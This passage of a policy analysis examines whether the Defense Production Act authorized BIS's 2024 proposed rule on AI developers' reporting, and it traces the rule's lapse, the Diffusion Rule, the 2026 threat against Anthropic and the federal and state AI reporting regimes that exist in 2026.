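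A study normally tries to answer a question and then ends. BIS called its project an "ongoing assessment", and quarterly reports could provide data for one, just as monthly employment figures do for studies of the labor market. But the rule would have looked more like a study if BIS had promised to publish an assessment every year or set a date when reporting would end unless BIS renewed it.

If a court had decided that the reporting requirement was not a study, BIS would have had to rely on the general words about administering the act. It could have argued that officials needed current information to decide whether to fund or prioritize AI for defense. But that argument could cover almost any information about an important industry, since it might one day help with such a decision.

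Mace asked the witnesses whether the government could use the same justification to demand sensitive plans from companies in any emerging technology. Thierer and Huddleston said yes, and Chilson said that the order offered "no limiting principle". They were right that BIS's reasoning could extend to batteries or biotechnology, but BIS could already survey those industries because Congress had given it broad power to study any part of the industrial base that supports national defense.

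The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* criticized Congress. The group, which campaigns for lower taxes, compared the act to the 2001 authorization for the use of military force, under which presidents waged the war on terror, and warned against granting open-ended powers. It quoted Phil Gramm, a former chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, calling the act the "most powerful and potentially dangerous American law". This is a good argument for amending the act but is less useful for showing that Biden broke it, since a law that is dangerous because of its breadth probably allows a lot.

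In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) read section 705 more narrowly. They described Title VII, which contains the section, as a "potpourri" of provisions meant to help run the act. In their view, the power to collect information exists to find weak points in supply chains that matter for war and other emergencies. They were writing about a different proposal that would have required developers to give the government access to the models themselves, and section 705 fits that much less easily than it fits a request for reports.

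### The major questions doctrine

Mehra thought a court might reject the order even if section 705(a) seemed broad enough to support it. Under the major questions doctrine, judges hesitate to find that Congress has given the executive branch a power of great economic or political significance unless it has done so clearly. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA*, in which the Supreme Court also told judges to consider the history and breadth of the power an agency claims. So a vague phrase in an old law may not be enough to support a major new program.

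She had little evidence that the AI reports were economically significant. She acknowledged that she had no specific cost figures and suggested that companies might need new staff and might release products later. BIS had estimated a small workload for very few companies, and the rule did not require anyone to delay a release. She had better evidence that the reports were politically significant, because state legislators had introduced 694 AI bills in 2024 and enacted 80 of them. Permanent reporting on AI safety tests was also new, which would have counted against BIS.

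The government's best reply would have been that Congress had clearly authorized compulsory reports, since section 705(a) expressly allows the government to require them from any person by regulation. A court could still have found it unclear whether safety tests were part of administering the act, but that is a narrower doubt than when an agency claims a kind of power the law never mentions.

Mehra noted that courts had traditionally applied the doctrine to agency regulations and called it "not inconceivable" that they would extend it to executive orders. If BIS had finalized its rule, challengers would have had an agency regulation to contest. According to Rozenshtein, the Supreme Court has since applied the doctrine to a president's own program, striking down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. That makes Mehra's warning more credible, although the tariffs affected far more of the economy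 than AI reports would have. Rozenshtein called Biden's use of the act "far more modest" than the Pentagon's threat in 2026.

Mehra also cited two older cases. One was *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against President Harry Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. She used it to show that judges do not simply accept a president's view of his own powers. The case supports only that point, because Truman had no statute authorizing the seizure, while Biden and BIS relied on one.

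*Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* is closer. It concerned President Bill Clinton's order under the Procurement Act, which lets the president act as he "shall deem necessary" to carry out its provisions. According to Mehra, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., still required a clear "nexus", or connection, between the order and the law's purposes, and the policy's possible good results were not enough.

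In its preamble, BIS links each kind of information to the needs of defense suppliers, apparently to pass such a test. The link is strong for the number of developers and the security of their models, but weak for some of the dangerous-capability tests. A court that applied the legal test to each question separately might have upheld part of the rule.

### A narrower order

Mehra conceded that the "broad language" of section 705(a) would give the president significant discretion over reporting requirements, as long as he used it for the act's purposes. She also thought that courts would probably defer to President Trump if he ordered AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities in order to guard against foreign adversaries.

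In her view, such an order would need a concrete connection to national defense, a specific threat and a tangible defense need. The first requirement follows from the wording of section 705(a). The other two come mainly from her reading of how presidents have used the act. They would be odd conditions for an industry study, because such a study may be needed to identify the threats and needs.

Her examples of lawful measures included a requirement that developers evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on defense networks. This would have gone further than Biden's order, which made companies report on their tests but did not tell them how to train their models. Her disagreement with BIS was therefore more about the government's reasons for demanding something of companies than about how much it could demand.

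No court ruled on the dispute. Bullock and colleagues knew of no lawsuit when they wrote in July 2024. A company could have refused to answer the January survey and defended itself in court, but none is known to have done so, and BIS never issued a final rule to challenge. On the Act's wording alone, the government had a good case for a one-time survey of who was building large models and how they protected them. Its case for permanent quarterly reports on dangerous capabilities was weaker, though not hopeless.

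## How the rule lapsed and what federal reporting exists in 2026

BIS did not finish the rule while Biden was president, so it never had to defend it in court. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. The Republican Party had promised in its July platform to repeal Biden's AI order, and Trump won the election on 5 November. He took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked the order that day through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders.

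The same day, Trump told agencies to hold back new rules until officials he had appointed could review them. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, which told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI. The reporting proposal was an obvious candidate, but it had no legal force, so BIS could comply by leaving it alone.

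BIS might have been able to finish in time. The Defense Production Act exempts the agency from most rulemaking procedures but requires at least 30 days for public comment on a regulation, which BIS had allowed. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024) shows that in December the Biden administration listed the proposal at the "final rule stage". This meant a final rule was the next planned step, though BIS had not necessarily written one.

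BIS gave no public reason for not publishing a final rule. If it had published one after the election, the new Congress could have overturned it under the Congressional Review Act with simple majorities and Trump's signature. BIS would then have needed new legislation to issue a substantially similar rule.

### Neither finished nor formally withdrawn

BIS does not seem to have formally withdrawn the proposal. The best place to check is the Unified Agenda, the government's list of planned regulations, which is published about twice a year and lists the proposal as number 0694-AJ55. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), published in September, more than seven months after the revocation, reports that the Trump administration's spring 2025 agenda still had the proposal at the final rule stage. This is weak evidence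 that anyone meant to finish it, because a proposal can stay at that stage for years after its comment period closes.

Later records do not settle the matter. The government released a new agenda on 7 July 2026 (Liu, 2026, *SEC's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*). The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarized the Commerce Department's part in *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, and did not list the AI reporting rule as pending, completed or withdrawn. It did list an old BIS proposal on brain-computer interfaces as withdrawn. But the firm covered only rules that affect international trade, so it might have left out a domestic reporting requirement.

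Two other official documents also do not mention the proposed rule. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year describes the three Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules that the department considered most important, on AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' *Regulatory Reform Report* lists the deregulatory actions that agencies completed in the 2025 fiscal year, and number 0694-AJ55 is not among Commerce's. A tracker of Federal Register documents also lists no final rule for the proposal that BIS published in September 2024.

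The proposal is therefore best described as abandoned, though it is not known to have been formally closed. Companies have no duties under it either way. BIS could not sensibly finalize it as written, because the amendment in the Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) cites Biden's revoked order as part of its legal authority. BIS could delete that citation and rely on the act alone, but it would probably have to ask for new public comments because the existing ones are more than two years old.

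### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS did finish a more ambitious AI regulation before Biden left office, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It published the framework on 15 January 2025 as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency has considered public comments. The rule revised the export controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights of some closed models, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The control on weights started at 10^26 training operations, like the reporting proposal, but required a license to send the weights abroad.

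Companies had until 15 May to comply with some of the requirements. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told BIS officials not to enforce it, but the text remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. The administration drafted a replacement but withdrew it in March 2026, as Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters. A former official attributed the withdrawal to disagreement within the administration over how to pursue AI dominance while protecting national security.

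The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after announcing the rescission. It did so in a new chip regulation, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that the old rule "has never been enforced".

Finalizing the reporting rule might therefore have achieved little. If BIS had published it in the same week of January 2025, the first notifications would have been due on 15 April, and Trump's officials could have told BIS before then not to enforce it. The rule would have remained in effect until BIS formally rescinded it, but a company that ignored it would have run little risk of prosecution. Opponents could, however, have challenged a final rule in court, and a judge might have decided whether section 705 allows quarterly reports on AI safety tests.

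### What revocation removed and what it left

Trump's revocation removed the instruction to Commerce to collect reports from AI developers and cluster owners, along with the order's definitions and interim thresholds. The power to demand information comes from section 705, and Obama's Executive Order 13603 delegates it to the Secretary of Commerce. The revocation left both in place. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) still treated Obama's order as in force in August 2026. While section 705 remains in force, BIS could send AI companies another questionnaire without a new executive order on AI.

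BIS still surveys other industries. According to the Department of Commerce, its industrial base regulations continue to provide for studies of whether industry can support the national defense. For example, the 3D printing survey that Newsroom America reported in November 2026 will cover the cost and time of getting parts qualified.

BIS also collects annual reports under another part of the act on offsets, the compensation that foreign governments demand when they buy American weapons, such as work for local factories. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Reporting for Calendar Year 2025 on Offsets Agreements* (2026), affected companies had to report the previous year's agreements and transactions by 15 June 2026. BIS gives Congress national totals and may not disclose a company's information without its permission.

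The offset reports show that permanent reporting can fit within the Defense Production Act. They are an imperfect precedent for the AI proposal because Congress dealt with them in their own section, 723, while BIS had to infer a similar power for AI from the general wording of section 705. A court could have taken section 723 as proof either that continuing reports are a normal part of the act or that Congress provides for them expressly when it wants them.

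BIS has not said publicly what happened to the answers to its January 2024 survey of AI companies. Revocation did not cancel the confidentiality protection in section 705(d) or require BIS to destroy the data, so the government may still hold a description of a few developers' plans and security measures as of early 2024. After almost three years, that description would be of little use for understanding current models.

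### The threat against Anthropic

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which would have been a much more forceful use of the act than the proposed reporting rule. Anthropic was supplying its Claude models to the Pentagon under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth wanted the company to agree to any lawful use.

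Hegseth threatened to use Title I, the power over defense contracts, while Biden had used Title VII to ask for information. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called Biden's use the more modest of the two, and he was right about the difference in burden. A company that answers a questionnaire can still decide what to sell and on what terms, and Hegseth wanted to take that choice away from Anthropic.

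The two uses also raise different legal issues, so a court could approve Biden's questions and reject Hegseth's demand, or the reverse. The issue with the reporting rule was whether safety tests belonged in a study of industry. In Anthropic's case, it was whether the power to put the government's order first includes a power to rewrite the seller's conditions.

After Anthropic refused, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of its products in defense work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. The lawsuit did not test Title I, because Hegseth had not carried out his threat to use it.

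In September 2026, Trump still said that the government could already rein in threats from AI with the Defense Production Act and existing national security laws, according to Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*. Two years earlier, Republican critics had argued that the act was not made for regulating AI. Phillips also reported that experts warned that no one had tested such Cold War tools against frontier models. That is largely true of Title I, but BIS had already used section 705 to survey AI developers in January 2024, although no court had reviewed that use.

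### When the act expires

Trump was relying on a law with only a few months left to run. In August the Congressional Research Service said most of the act would expire on 30 September 2026, but by 18 September Phillips was reporting that it would expire in December. Trump also used the act on 22 October, after the September date had passed, to support petroleum production, as EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) describe. December is therefore the current expiry month.

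The exact day is probably 11 December. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported that a short-term funding package moved the expiry of a cybersecurity law to that date. Congress often extends several expiring laws in one package, but DiMolfetta was writing about the cybersecurity law, so the date here is inferred from the timing.

Section 705, which lets the government demand information from companies, would expire with most of the act. The expiry clause exempts a few provisions, such as the one on reviewing foreign investments. If the act lapsed, BIS could not use section 705 to send AI developers another compulsory survey until Congress renewed the act.

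A longer renewal is before Congress. H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend the expiring provisions to 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41 to 0 on 15 April, but as of mid-August it had no companion bill in the Senate.

The bill would affect a repeat of Hegseth's threat more than a repeat of Biden's survey. The president could use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. He does not need a declared emergency now, but he must judge that using Title I is necessary or appropriate for national defense. He must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The new condition would limit the president, but not very strictly, because presidents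 often declare national emergencies and leave many in force for years.

The Congressional Research Service mentions no change to section 705 in its summary of the bill. The bill would strengthen information-gathering by having federal agencies report on their own strategies for using the act. It would also widen the definition of national defense to emphasize public health events, which could indirectly help a future survey about AI and biological weapons.

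### What the government can learn now

Under the proposed rule, BIS would have asked about training, the protection of model weights, red-teaming results, and other safety or national security matters. It would also have received advance notice of large training runs and clusters. No known federal arrangement in 2026 fully replaces this reporting.

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 led to a framework that the government has not published, so outsiders cannot compare its terms with the four topics or tell exactly what companies send to whom. Whether the framework could bind companies would also depend on its statutory authority.

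Companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's current term for AI in general. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

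Outside auditors could examine a company's security and testing more closely than BIS could through a questionnaire. But the government would learn their findings only if the auditors or the companies shared them, and none of these deadlines is for reporting to an agency. A company could also leave the accord without facing the fine or prison term that section 705 provides for refusing to answer.

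The clearest binding federal duties concern chips abroad. Under the November 2026 regulation, exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), shipments to qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter or other party making the transfer reports them. The regulation also requires licenses for chips in overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries.

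BIS will therefore learn more about some foreign clusters and their customers than it would have under the 2024 proposal, which applied only to covered U.S. persons and did not specifically ask about customers, but it will learn much less about clusters in the United States. An American company that builds a cluster of 100,000 advanced chips in Texas for its own use would have had to notify BIS under the proposal, but the November regulation on exports and overseas transfers does not require it to.

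Three proposals in Congress would go further. All would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Their reach differs:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, although the regulator could still act against a dangerous model.
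- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. They would presumably have to give the regulator enough information to decide.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could observe tests directly.

These powers would be binding, but none of the three is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Unlike BIS under the proposed rule, government evaluators would not have to rely on the tests developers chose. New legislation would also avoid the dispute over section 705, because a law on AI would give the regulator its power to collect safety information.

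Some states already require reports. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and to send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports to the state within 72 hours from January 2027. Both laws are binding, but federal officials have to rely on the states to share what they receive. KPMG's *Regulatory Recap* (2026) also lists Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act among the laws signed in July.

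The largest remaining gap is the lack of advance notice of training runs. An incident report comes after something has gone wrong, and an audit or pre-release review may come after a developer has finished training. Under the BIS proposal, developers would have told the government about some training runs up to six months before the runs began, when officials could still have asked how the developer planned to protect the model from theft.
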